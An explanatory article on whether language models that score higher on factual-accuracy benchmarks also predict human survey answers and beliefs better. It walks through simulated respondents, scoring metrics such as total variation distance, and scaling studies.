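# Factual accuracy and predicting human judgement: why language models that know more do not always simulate people better

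## Is it true, and will people believe it? Two questions put to language models

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, trained by predicting what comes next in an enormous body of human writing. That writing contains many facts, along with people's mistakes and feelings about them. A newsroom might therefore ask a model whether a claim is true, while a pollster might ask it what the public will say about the claim. Researchers disagree about whether getting better at the first task makes a model better at the second. This matters in practice because survey companies have begun to offer simulated answers in place of real ones.

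The invented headline "Swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years, doctors confirm" is false, since gum normally leaves the body within days, and a model used for fact-checking should label it false. But if 55 out of 100 adults who read the headline judged it accurate, a model simulating those readers should give a figure close to 55. If it predicted that almost nobody would believe the headline because it is untrue, its estimate would be far too low, even though it was correct about gum.

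### The terms

*Veracity* is whether a claim is true. *Perceived accuracy* is how true people judge it to be. The gum headline is false, but 55 people in a hundred believe it, so its perceived accuracy is fairly high. Veracity does not apply to many survey questions. For example, a fact-checker cannot look up whether someone ought to approve of the president.

*Human-judgement prediction* is the task of predicting how people will answer a question. Testers score the predictions against people's actual answers. They often ask for a *response distribution*, the share of a group that picks each answer. For the gum headline, this might be 55 percent "accurate", 30 percent "inaccurate" and 15 percent "not sure". A model that names only the most popular answer leaves out these shares, so it would give the same reply whether 55 or 95 percent of people chose "accurate".

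A researcher can get a distribution from a model by asking for the percentages directly or by simulating individuals and combining their answers. A *persona prompt* is an instruction to answer as a person with stated traits, for example a 54-year-old woman from Ohio who finished high school and votes Republican. Running many such prompts, with personas that mirror the population, produces a *silicon sample*, which is a set of survey answers generated by a model instead of people. A *digital twin* is a simulated respondent built from one real person's earlier answers, so it represents that individual rather than a type of person.

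The type of model also matters. A *base model* has been trained only to predict text. If a prompt begins "My uncle always told me that swallowed gum", a base model will continue it the way such sentences usually continue, probably by saying that the gum stays in the stomach for seven years. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model that developers have trained further to follow requests and give preferred answers. A typical chat assistant, which is a model of this kind, would finish the sentence and then point out that the uncle was mistaken. Adding that correction is good behaviour in an assistant but an error in a simulation of the uncle.

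### What a veracity benchmark measures

A *veracity benchmark* tests a model's answers against the facts. A current example is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and publishes rankings. For the first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), an automated agent drew 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Each question had to have one short, exact answer that only an expert would know.

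The agent then revised or threw out the faulty questions. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several defensible answers, so the agent rewrote it to ask about a 2020 Privy Council case. The agent dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, because answering it requires remembering one page but no understanding of Python.

The model under test answers from memory, without a search tool, and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. A second model compares each answer with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades. In one question, the model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, while a reply in which the model says it is not certain counts as not attempted. Public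 opinion does not affect the grade, so 24.8 would still be the right answer if every engineer said 28.0.

The four grades let the testers score knowledge and guessing separately. *Accuracy* is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The *hallucination rate* is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of giving a partial answer or admitting ignorance. A net score, from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

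In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the question set with a harder one, version 1.1, without the questions that had become too easy for the leading models. The new set has 3,000 questions, according to its methods description. The table gives results for four leading models at the start of November 2026, taken from two Artificial Analysis sources, the results page for *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The two figures marked "about" are calculated from the other columns.

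| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest, 20 points behind. They tied on the net score because Fable 5.1 usually guessed on questions it could not answer correctly, while Argon hardly ever did. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which came second in accuracy to the newer Claude Fable 5.2. Astra gave a wrong answer on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

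Models' knowledge has still grown quickly. When Jackson and colleagues published the first version in November 2025, the best accuracy of any model was 39%, on the easier set of questions. They also found that a model's general ability was a poor guide to how reliable its facts were. A more capable model therefore does not necessarily know more, which matters to the argument that better models make better simulators.

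These scores do not directly measure how well a model predicts people, because the benchmark contains reference answers but no human answers. A high hallucination rate also does not make a model more like a person. If a model wrongly guesses 28.0 for coal coke, there is no reason to expect engineers to make the same mistake, and most members of the public would presumably say they did not know.

### Who uses simulated respondents, and what counts as a right answer from one

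The demand for predicting human judgement comes largely from pollsters, market researchers and social scientists, and much of the reason is money. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) report in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview. They also report that by the start of June 2026 the polling company Gallup had announced research into whether simulated respondents could work for its business, and that other survey firms had launched similar projects and products over the previous year. Morris and colleagues were writing for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in finding that simulated respondents can't replace them. However, they describe their method in detail and say they tried to build the strongest version of the idea they could.

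To build their silicon sample, the researchers drew 1,000 adult citizens from US census survey records, so each simulated respondent had a real person's age, sex, race, education, income and location. Census records do not cover politics, so they used statistical models fitted to about 15,000 of Verasight's past interviews to fill in a likely party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of the economy and news diet. They then gave each profile to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which returned a probability for every possible answer to 16 survey questions. For example, it might put one respondent at 65 percent likely to approve of Donald Trump's presidency, 30 percent likely to disapprove and 5 percent likely not to know. The researchers weighted and added up these probabilities to estimate the national distribution of answers. In one variant, they also asked the model directly for the national percentages and averaged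 the two sets of figures.

Verasight, like much of the industry, calls these respondents digital twins. None of them copies a particular person's earlier answers, so in the stricter sense they are a silicon sample.

Morris and colleagues treated the percentages from Verasight's real interviews as the right answers and measured the simulation's error in percentage points. The simulation came within about two points on approval of Trump but missed by almost thirteen on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela. The real percentages are themselves estimates, because a different thousand people would have given slightly different ones. To measure this variation, the researchers repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 from their real interviews and compared each sample with the full set. An error of that size doesn't count against a simulator, since a real poll would have it too. The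 heating value of coal coke doesn't depend on who is sampled, and it doesn't change, whereas a poll result holds for one population at one time.

Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, list further uses from the academic literature, including trying out variations on an experiment, simulating groups that are hard to reach, and putting questions to simulated people in historical settings. Early results were encouraging, which is part of the appeal. In replication studies that they cite, the older model GPT-4 reproduced between 73 and 81 percent of the main effects in dozens of published psychology experiments, but only 46 to 63 percent of the interactions, where the size of one effect depends on another factor, such as a person's politics.

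Their own experiment resembles the gum example. They had 522 people, recruited online, rate the accuracy of political news headlines from 0 to 10. Of these, 278 saw no accuracy label, and 244 saw a label from an AI system, ranging from "Inaccurate" to "Accurate". For every rating, the researchers wrote a persona prompt that gave the person's political affiliation, their age bracket, gender and education where recorded, and then the headline and any label. GPT-5.2 and two much smaller models, Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.2, each responded with a single whole number. The researchers ran the same statistical analysis on the human and simulated ratings to check whether a scientist would draw the same conclusions from both.

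In this design, the correct answers are whatever the 522 people said, even where their answers were partisan. They rated headlines that leaned towards their own side about half a point higher than headlines that leaned towards the other side. GPT-5.2 produced a gap of 0.43 points, compared with the human 0.50, and Llama 3.2 produced almost none. Hoq and Weninger count the missing gap as a failure because the model is supposed to stand in for these readers, though it would be a strength in a fact-checker.

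The two kinds of test also differ in how many results a tester can check. For coal coke, there is only one number. For a set of headlines, a tester can compare individual ratings, the response distribution, the gap between political groups, or the change a label causes. A simulator may do well on one of these and poorly on another, so a claim that a model "predicts people" means little unless it specifies the comparison and the scoring formula.

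### Three views of how the two abilities are related

One view is that a model that knows more about the world should simulate people better, because it has also learned more about them, including their misconceptions. Another is that knowledge can make simulations worse, because a model that knows the correct answer tends to give it even when speaking for someone who would not have known it. A third is that knowledge matters less than the form of the researcher's question and how developers trained the model after it had learned to predict text.

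## How a model can know every fact and still mispredict people

The example below adds three headlines to the one about chewing gum. The percentages are fictional and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Headline | True or false | Readers who believe it | Model A's prediction | Model B's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular exercise lowers the risk of heart disease | True | 80% | 100% | 75% |
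| Bananas are slightly radioactive | True | 40% | 100% | 45% |
| Swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years | False | 55% | 0% | 60% |
| Astronomers find a second moon hidden behind the first | False | 10% | 0% | 15% |

The tester asks both models what percentage of readers will believe each headline. Model A answers 100 for every true headline and 0 for every false one. Model B's answer is always 5 points off the real figure.

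Suppose the tester now grades the same answers for truth, counting any answer above 50% as "true". A gets all four right and B gets only two. B misjudges the bananas and gum headlines, as most readers do. Those errors are faults in a fact-checker, but any accurate simulation of these readers would include them.

### Measuring the distance from people's answers

To score the predictions, the tester needs a measure of how far one set of percentages lies from another. A common choice is *total variation distance*, or TVD, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares, ignoring plus and minus signs:

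TVD(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

Here P(k) is the share of people who pick answer k, and Q(k) is the share the model predicts. Suppose that 55% of readers call the gum headline accurate, 30% call it inaccurate and 15% are not sure, while a model predicts 45%, 30% and 25%. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 points, which add up to 20, and half of that is 10 points, or 0.10. A tenth of the simulated readers would have to switch answers for the prediction to match. The formula halves the sum because each switch lowers one share and raises another. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the model predicts only answers that nobody gave.

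When a question has only two answers, as in the table, the distance is the gap between the two percentages. Model A misses by 20, 60, 55 and 10 points, an average of 36.25. Model B's average is 5.

Whether an error of 36.25 points is bad depends on how well someone could do without knowing anything. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, a benchmark built from 20 existing sets of human answers, use a uniform guess for comparison, meaning a prediction that gives every answer the same share. Their score is:

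S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, uniform guess))

A perfect prediction scores 100, one as accurate as the uniform guess scores 0, and anything less accurate than that guess scores below 0. In the example, the uniform guess is 50% for every headline, which misses by 30, 10, 5 and 40 points, an average of 21.25. Model A misses by an average of 36.25 points, so it scores 100 × (1 − 36.25/21.25), or about −71. It got every fact right, but its predictions are less accurate than guessing 50% for every headline. Model B scores about 76.

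Hu and colleagues adjust the formula to divide the model's error on each question by the uniform guess's average error across the whole dataset. Without this change, the formula would divide by zero whenever people split exactly evenly, because the uniform guess would have an error of zero. Nearly even splits would also distort the scores. On the gum headline, the uniform guess is only 5 points off, so Model B, which is also 5 points off, would score 0, and Model A would score −1,000. With 21.25 as the divisor, B scores 76 and A scores −159.

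This makes S depend on the questions as well as the model. An average error of 5 points gives an S of 76 here, but it would give 50 on a dataset where the uniform guess was off by 10 points on average. An S of 60 on one set of questions may therefore reflect smaller errors than an S of 70 on another.

### The choice of metric can change the verdict

Model A looks much better if the tester uses correlation, which measures whether higher predictions go with higher belief. Its answers have a correlation of about 0.54 with the readers' beliefs, because readers in the example believe the true headlines more often than the false ones. Model B's correlation is 0.99. Correlation is undefined for a constant guess of 50%, since the prediction never changes. A's predictions therefore contain some information about what readers believe, even though A scores worse than the constant guess on S. That could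 be useful to an editor who only wants a rough idea of which headlines readers will find more believable, but not to a pollster who has to publish a percentage.

Among real models, the one that best matches the pattern of human answers can be less accurate about their actual levels. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares simulated and human answers in an experiment on affordable housing, using each group's average answer to each question. One such group is renters from one party. Google's Gemma 2 had the highest correlation with the human averages, at 0.80, but its typical error was 0.64. Microsoft's Phi had the smallest error, 0.38, but a lower correlation of 0.75. Gemma 2 is therefore the better simulator for a researcher who needs the pattern across groups, and Phi is better for one who needs the actual levels.

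Averages can also hide a lack of variety. A third model in that experiment, Qwen, had nearly the same correlation as Phi, but in the median group its answers varied only about a tenth as much as people's. Total variation distance detects this. In a subset of the groups, Qwen's average distance from the human answers was 0.56, while two matched samples of real people were 0.10 apart.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, another distance measure that is standard in statistics, becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to an answer that somebody chose. Model A does this on all four headlines, so its penalty would be infinite however well it did elsewhere. Hu and colleagues give this as a reason for preferring total variation distance. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) compared models with respondents to the World Values Survey and found that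 Kullback–Leibler divergence and mean squared distance were only weakly correlated. Libovický recommends reporting several metrics.

Another measure, common in misinformation research, is *discernment*, the share of true claims a person believes minus the share of false claims they believe. (Where people rate accuracy on a scale, Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, subtract the average rating of false news from that of true news.) The readers in the example believe the true headlines 60% of the time and the false ones 32.5% of the time, so their discernment is 0.275. Model A's answers have a discernment of 1.0, the maximum, and Model B's have 0.225. High discernment is good in a reader or a fact-checker, but a simulator should match the readers' discernment, and Model A's is far too high.

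A model can also match people's discernment and still mispredict their judgements of individual headlines. A model that swapped the figures for the two true headlines, and those for the two false ones, would predict 40, 80, 10 and 55. Its discernment would match people's exactly, at 0.275, but its average error would be 42.5 points and its S would be −100.

Pfänder and Altay also measure *skepticism bias*, which is the error on true news minus the error on false news. The example's readers rate the true headlines 40 points short of full belief and the false ones 32.5 points too high, so they have a skepticism bias of 7.5 points. Model B's is only 2.5 points. A simulator can therefore nearly match readers' discernment and still make the public look more trusting than it is.

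### A model that answers both questions

Whether headlines are true and what readers will believe are questions with different right answers, but one model can answer both well if it keeps track of which one it is answering. Suppose a Model C gives A's answers to the first question and B's answers to the second. It would score 100% on veracity and 76 on S.

*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) uses surveys that ask each person for the answer to a question and for the share of other people who will give each answer. One example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Someone who knows that the capital is Harrisburg can answer "no" and still predict that most others will say "yes".

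McCoy and Prelec use the gap between people's votes and their predictions of how others will vote to find the truth even when the majority is wrong. In one of their examples, misleading evidence is so common that most people vote for answer A whichever answer is right. A gets 80% of the votes if it is correct and 70% if B is. People who know these odds but not the answer will predict a share between 70% and 80%. If A actually gets 70%, it is less popular than people predicted, which points to B. The method works only because people's predictions about others carry information that their own votes lack.

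People's predictions about others are not fully independent of their own answers, though. McCoy and Prelec cite a study that asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". About half agreed, and they predicted that 61% of other students would too, while those who refused predicted that 30% would agree. It can be reasonable to treat one's own view as weak evidence of what others think, but someone who does this and knows an unusual fact will tend to overestimate how many others know it.

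Language models can estimate a group's answers when asked, at least for opinions. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, how Americans in general and six groups, such as Republicans and Protestants, would answer 59 survey questions about the economy. The model's estimated response distributions had an average total variation distance of 0.142, compared with 0.271 for a uniform guess, so its error was almost 50% lower. The test has little bearing on the gum problem, however, because opinion questions have no correct answer that the model could give instead of the group's answer.

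A low S by itself does not show what went wrong. Model A may have no information about what readers believe, or it may have good information but not use it because it answers every question as if it were about truth. Rewording the question might fix the second problem but would not fix the first.

### Two senses of "distinct"

Calling truth and human judgement distinct objectives could mean that they have different right answers for some items, as they do for the gum headline. Anyone can confirm this by comparing the two answer keys, without running a model.

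A stronger claim is that the two benchmarks rank models differently, so that the most factually accurate models are not the best at simulating people. Whether this is true depends on which models developers have built, and only testing them can settle it. If Models A and B were the only models, the rankings would be opposite, but if every model resembled C and differed only in overall quality, the rankings would be identical, even though the answer keys would still differ about gum.

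Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so there is good reason to expect similar rankings on factual accuracy and on simulating people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.82 between pairs of well-known benchmarks. On five core benchmarks, a single factor accounts for 90% of the variation between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation between 156 models on ten benchmarks. A larger or better-trained model may follow instructions more reliably, know more facts and know more about people. This general ability could raise both its veracity score and its simulation score without either skill causing the other.

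In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks with different purposes rank models differently. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that knowledge and reasoning tests ranked models about as similarly as tests of the same kind did. They also hid a fifth of the individual results and tried to predict them, once from a single ability score per model and once from separate scores for each model on each benchmark. For pairs of knowledge and reasoning tests, the separate scores hardly improved the predictions.

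The exception was a pair of safety tests. Refusal benchmarks check whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks check whether it avoids turning down harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, and separate scores improved the predictions several times more here than on the other tests. A model could in principle do well on both by refusing only harmful requests, but the fact that a Model C is possible doesn't guarantee that developers have built one.

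Having a model reason before it answers can make its answers less accurate but closer to people's on some questions, and improve both measures on others. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared seven models' answers before and after the models wrote out a long chain of reasoning. The questions were about whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had answered each one. On one set of questions, reasoning lowered a Qwen model's accuracy from 69% to 64% but brought its response distribution closer to people's. Three other models showed the same pattern. On the other two sets, accuracy rose for all seven models, and the distribution moved closer to people's in 13 of the 14 cases. The "correct" answers here concern the meaning of sentences rather than facts about the world, so the result is only an analogy for the gum headline.

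*Safetywashing* (2024) describes a way to check how much a new benchmark adds to existing ones. The researcher combines each model's results on standard ability tests into one general score, then correlates that score with results on the new benchmark. A high correlation suggests that the benchmark mostly measures general ability. The test format can inflate the correlation, since Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted whether two benchmarks would rank models similarly better than a shared subject did.

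Hu and colleagues found that models' simulation scores rose closely with their scores on a knowledge-heavy exam, but such a correlation shows how models rank against each other and doesn't show how accurate they are on individual questions. Suppose three models, from least to most capable, predict that 5, 15 and 25 percent of readers will believe the gum headline, and 55 percent do. The most capable model could be the best fact-checker and the best simulator of the three, and its prediction would still be 30 points too low.

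## The view that knowledge makes a better simulator

What people believe is a fact about the world, and a model can learn it like any other. A model has to know something about readers to predict that 55 percent of them will believe the gum headline. It helps to know that the seven-year story is old, that parents tell it to children and that few people ever look it up. A model learns this from the same text from which it learns how digestion works. An article debunking the myth covers both, because it has to describe the false belief before correcting it.

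The argument also applies to questions that have no factual answer. Knowledge of food prices, the last election and how Nigerians usually answer such surveys would help a model predict how Nigerian farmers rate their government.

### What models learn about people from text

Social norms offer a fairly clean test of whether text can teach a model what people think. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate behaviours were in 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. Each scenario had about 40 ratings on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating of each scenario, then measured how far its estimates and each participant's own ratings fell from the averages. GPT-4.5 came closer than every participant, and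 three models from later in 2025 came closer than 96 to 99 percent of participants.

The comparison favours the models, because they estimated an average while the participants gave their own views. A participant who sees nothing wrong with whistling on a bus is scored as less accurate for saying so. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting their sense of a shared standard. Even without the human comparison, GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the average ratings, though it also made some large errors. It estimated 2.73 for reading in church, while the participants' average was 6.43, perhaps because they pictured a Bible or a hymn book. Different models tended to err in the same direction, so averaging their answers would not remove the errors.

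Norms are also the easiest case for the knowledge view. Whether shouting in a lift is rude depends on what people think of it, so knowing the norm and predicting the ratings are almost the same task. Norms have no equivalent of the gum headline, where the truth differs from what the public believes.

Forecasting an experiment is harder, because the model has to predict how a message or situation will change people's answers. Jan Woike and co-authors compared forecasts of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-3.5's forecasts had a correlation of only 0.07 with the real effects, compared with 0.89 for its successor, GPT-4, and 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 human experts. The knowledge view predicts a jump like this, although GPT-4 was also better than GPT-3.5 at almost everything else.

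Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, tested GPT-4 much more broadly, on 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. The model simulated people's answers under each condition, and the researchers calculated the effects from the differences. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization alone does not explain it. However, the simulated effects were too large, by a factor of about two according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. So a health campaign could use such forecasts to choose between two messages, but not to decide whether the better one is worth the money.

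### SimBench and the effect of size

None of these tests covers enough models to show whether models that know more also predict people better. Hu and colleagues built SimBench for such comparisons and published it in October 2025. Its 20 datasets include choices between gambles, moral dilemmas, ratings of jokes, personality questionnaires, general-knowledge questions and large opinion surveys from Europe, Africa and Latin America. The participants came from more than 130 countries.

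The benchmark has two parts. In the first, a model predicts the distribution of all responses to each of 7,167 questions. The second has 6,343 predictions for narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. Base models and instruction-tuned models give their predictions in different ways, which matters for the view that training and question format come first. A model's final score is its average S.

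Hu and colleagues tested 45 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.80. Its predictions had an average total variation distance of 0.19 from people's answers, compared with 0.35 for the uniform guess. Most models scored below 20, and ten were less accurate than the uniform guess.

Larger models usually did better. The table shows the scores for two families of instruction-tuned models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Size is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

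| Parameters | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | −12.0 | |
| 7 or 8 billion | 6.4 | −0.2 |
| 14 billion | 20.8 | |
| 32 billion | 23.8 | |
| 70 or 72 billion | 27.6 | 16.6 |
| 405 billion | | 28.4 |

Hu and colleagues describe the trend as log-linear, meaning that each doubling in size adds roughly the same number of points, about five for Llama 3.1. An extra five points therefore takes 8 billion more parameters for the smallest Llama in the table but 405 billion more for the largest. Some larger models also scored lower than smaller ones. The Llama 3.1 base model with 70 billion parameters scored 1.2, while the one with 8 billion scored 4.1. Google's Gemma 3 base model with 27 billion parameters scored below the one with 12 billion.

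Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.80 without reasoning before it answered and 39.46 with it, while OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.77 to 28.99 when it reasoned for longer. This fits the knowledge view, since reasoning can't supply information that a model never learned. Hu and colleagues instead suggest that step-by-step reasoning makes predictions too rational for people who often answer by rule of thumb.

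### A correlation from eight models

The most direct evidence for this view comes from comparing models' SimBench scores with their scores on other benchmarks. Hu and colleagues could find reliable results on five other benchmarks for only eight of their models. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the published correlations.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with S | 95% interval |
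| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 0.94 | 0.69 to 0.99 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 0.86 | 0.40 to 0.97 |
| IF-Eval | Following precise instructions | 0.79 | 0.18 to 0.96 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between answers | 0.71 | 0.01 to 0.94 |
| OTIS AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.48 | −0.34 to 0.89 |

The order is what the knowledge view predicts, with the broad exam at the top and mathematics at the bottom. But eight models are very few, and the intervals show how much the correlations could owe to the choice of models. The standard method for calculating them first converts the correlation r to a quantity z, whose sampling error is easier to work with:

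z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The standard error of z is 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. With eight models, that is 1/√5, or about 0.447. For MMLU-Pro, r is 0.939 before rounding, so z is 1.73. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from 0.85 to 2.61, which corresponds to correlations from 0.69 to 0.99.

So MMLU-Pro scores and simulation scores almost certainly rise together among models like these. For mathematics, the data are compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a very strong positive one. The two intervals overlap, so the ranking of the two benchmarks is less certain than the gap between 0.94 and 0.48 suggests. A proper test of the gap would also need the correlation between MMLU-Pro and the mathematics test, because both figures come from the same eight models. The calculation treats the models as independent, but models from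 one developer often share training data and methods, which would make the true intervals wider.

Testing more models would narrow the intervals, but size and general ability could still explain both scores. If general ability had a correlation of 0.97 with each score, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.97 × 0.97, or 0.94, between them, even if knowing more facts did not improve simulation. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare models with the same general ability but different amounts of factual knowledge.

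### Adding computing power and little else

The first half of *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, July 2026) removed some of the differences between models by using 85 small models that share one basic design and one source of web text. The models range from 0.2 to 12 billion parameters and also differ in how much text they processed. The largest training budget, measured in arithmetic operations, was 100 times the smallest.

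The researchers tested the models on opinions, behaviour and life outcomes. For opinions, a model predicts how a narrowly defined group answered the World Values Survey, such as religious working-class women of a particular age in rural Bangladesh. The behavioural task uses Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. In one experiment, a person repeatedly presses one of four keys to win points, and the model predicts the next key from the earlier presses and rewards. For life outcomes, the model is given a person's answers to earlier rounds of Americans' Changing Lives, a study that began in 1986, and predicts one of their answers from 2019, such as how often they talk to friends and relatives on the phone.

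Ziems and colleagues measured errors as *loss*. In the behavioural and life-outcome tasks, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to what the person did. For example, if the model gave 80 percent to the key the person pressed, the loss is −ln(0.8), or 0.22, compared with 1.61 if it gave that key 20 percent. For opinions, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the survey's response distribution and the model's. Lower loss is better, so a negative correlation between a benchmark and the loss means models with higher benchmark scores tend to predict people better.

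Loss fell steadily as computing power rose. Computing power explained 97% of the variation in loss on the behavioural task, 88% on life outcomes and 85% on opinions. Differences between developers can't account for this, since the models share a design and were trained on text from the same source. The result supports the claim that models learn to predict people from ordinary web text. It doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, because a model trained with more computing power also improves at reasoning and language.

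The forecasts that Ziems and colleagues draw from these trends need more caution. They estimate that 83 times as much computing power could bring the loss on opinions in Myanmar close to zero, from 0.48 for the best of the larger models they tested. Their arithmetic assumes that every tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by a fixed amount. The scaling equation that they give earlier implies a fixed percentage instead:

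log(loss) ≈ β × log(computing power) + α

With their slope of −0.25 for β, 83 times the computing power would still leave a loss of about 0.16. For life outcomes, the best model predicted 65% of answers correctly, and they estimate that another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power.

### Why the link is strong for Canada and weak for Pakistan

In the second half of the study, the researchers examined 35 publicly available base models with up to 70 billion parameters, mostly from 2024 or earlier. They combined each model's results on tests of knowledge, common sense, reasoning, mathematics and programming into one score for general ability. This score accounted for 62% of the variation between models on those tests.

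More capable models usually predicted Canadian opinions better, with general ability explaining 60% of the variation in how well models did. It explained only 8% of the variation for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan.

Ziems and colleagues attribute the difference to the training text. They counted mentions of ten large cities from each country or territory in a sample of web text, leaving out ambiguous names such as Hyderabad, which is in both Pakistan and India. General ability tended to be more closely linked to accurate simulation for places with more mentions, with a correlation of 0.7. City names are a crude measure, and the sample comes from the text used to train the 85 small models, while the 35 larger ones were trained on other data. Still, the pattern makes sense if a model needs to be trained on text about the particular people it simulates. High exam scores would then indicate that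 a model's training covered Canadians, who appear often in English web text, but would not indicate the same for Pakistanis.

The controlled models fit this account, with computing power explaining about 90% of the variation in their loss for Myanmar. More training on the same text helped them simulate people who seldom appear in it, even though general ability poorly predicted which of the 35 larger models would do well.

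A follow-up to the work on social norms provides similar evidence. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) covers more than 25,000 participants in 90 societies, who rated 150 scenarios. It finds that models that do very well on American norms underestimate how much norms differ between societies.

### Which kinds of knowledge go with better predictions

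For Canadian opinions, common-sense tests predict low loss better than a test of truthfulness does, which is evidence against the view that factual accuracy itself makes models better simulators. Scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that counts popular misconceptions as wrong answers, have a correlation of −0.47 with the loss. The correlation is −0.73 for HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and −0.78 for Winograd, another test of common sense. For the programming test HumanEval, it is −0.38. Knowing how ordinary situations usually go seems to matter more for simulating Canadians than avoiding popular errors. With only 35 models, though, the 95% intervals for TruthfulQA (−0.69 to −0.16) and HellaSwag (−0.86 to −0.52) overlap.

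For life outcomes, TruthfulQA has the strongest correlation with loss, at −0.43, followed by MMLU-Pro at −0.36. A gap of 0.07 is far too small to rank the two with this many models. The published figures for this task also do not fit together. Ziems and colleagues report that general ability explains 60% of the variation in loss, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.77. A combined score can correlate more strongly with loss than any of its parts, but only up to a limit. If the strongest single correlation is 0.43 and the combined score captures 62% of the variation in the benchmarks, it can explain at most 0.43² / 0.62, or about 30%, of the variation in loss. The two results must therefore come from different sets of models or benchmarks, or one of them is wrong. The 60% figure is weak support for the knowledge view until someone explains the discrepancy.

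Some of the behavioural experiments support the view more clearly. In an experiment on how people seek rewards, loss had a correlation of −0.80 with scores on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, but only −0.38 with scores on the instruction-following test. Other experiments showed almost no link with general ability. Across the experiments, general ability explained between 2% and 72% of the variation, and the type of experiment did not predict how much.

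### Behaviour that scale does not help to predict

Ziems and colleagues expect that scale alone will not improve predictions for at least a third of the behavioural experiments. In one of these, extra computing power did not lower the loss. In seven others, loss was only weakly related to accuracy, so a model could assign better probabilities to people's choices without predicting noticeably more of them correctly.

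The difficult experiments share some features. In the one where loss did not fall, the rewards for different options were linked, so a player could use one result to infer another. People may make these inferences using different shortcuts from the ones models use. Others involve risky choices, where the same person can behave differently from one session to the next. In a few, the participants differed from the general population or from each other, for example in how willing they were to wait for a reward.

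To test whether the models simply lacked examples of the behaviour, the researchers trained seven small models, with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, on the Psych-101 data and retested them on five of the hardest experiments. Larger models had a statistically significant advantage in only one, the experiment with people who differed in their willingness to wait. In the other four, size made no reliable difference. Size did help in two easier experiments, used for comparison, after the same training, so the training method was not at fault. Nobody has shown whether the results from the four experiments would hold for models far larger than 8 billion parameters.

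### Results from newer models

The 35 larger models in that study were all base models, while most people who simulate respondents use instruction-tuned ones. Tests from 2026 with newer instruction-tuned models support the knowledge view less than SimBench does.

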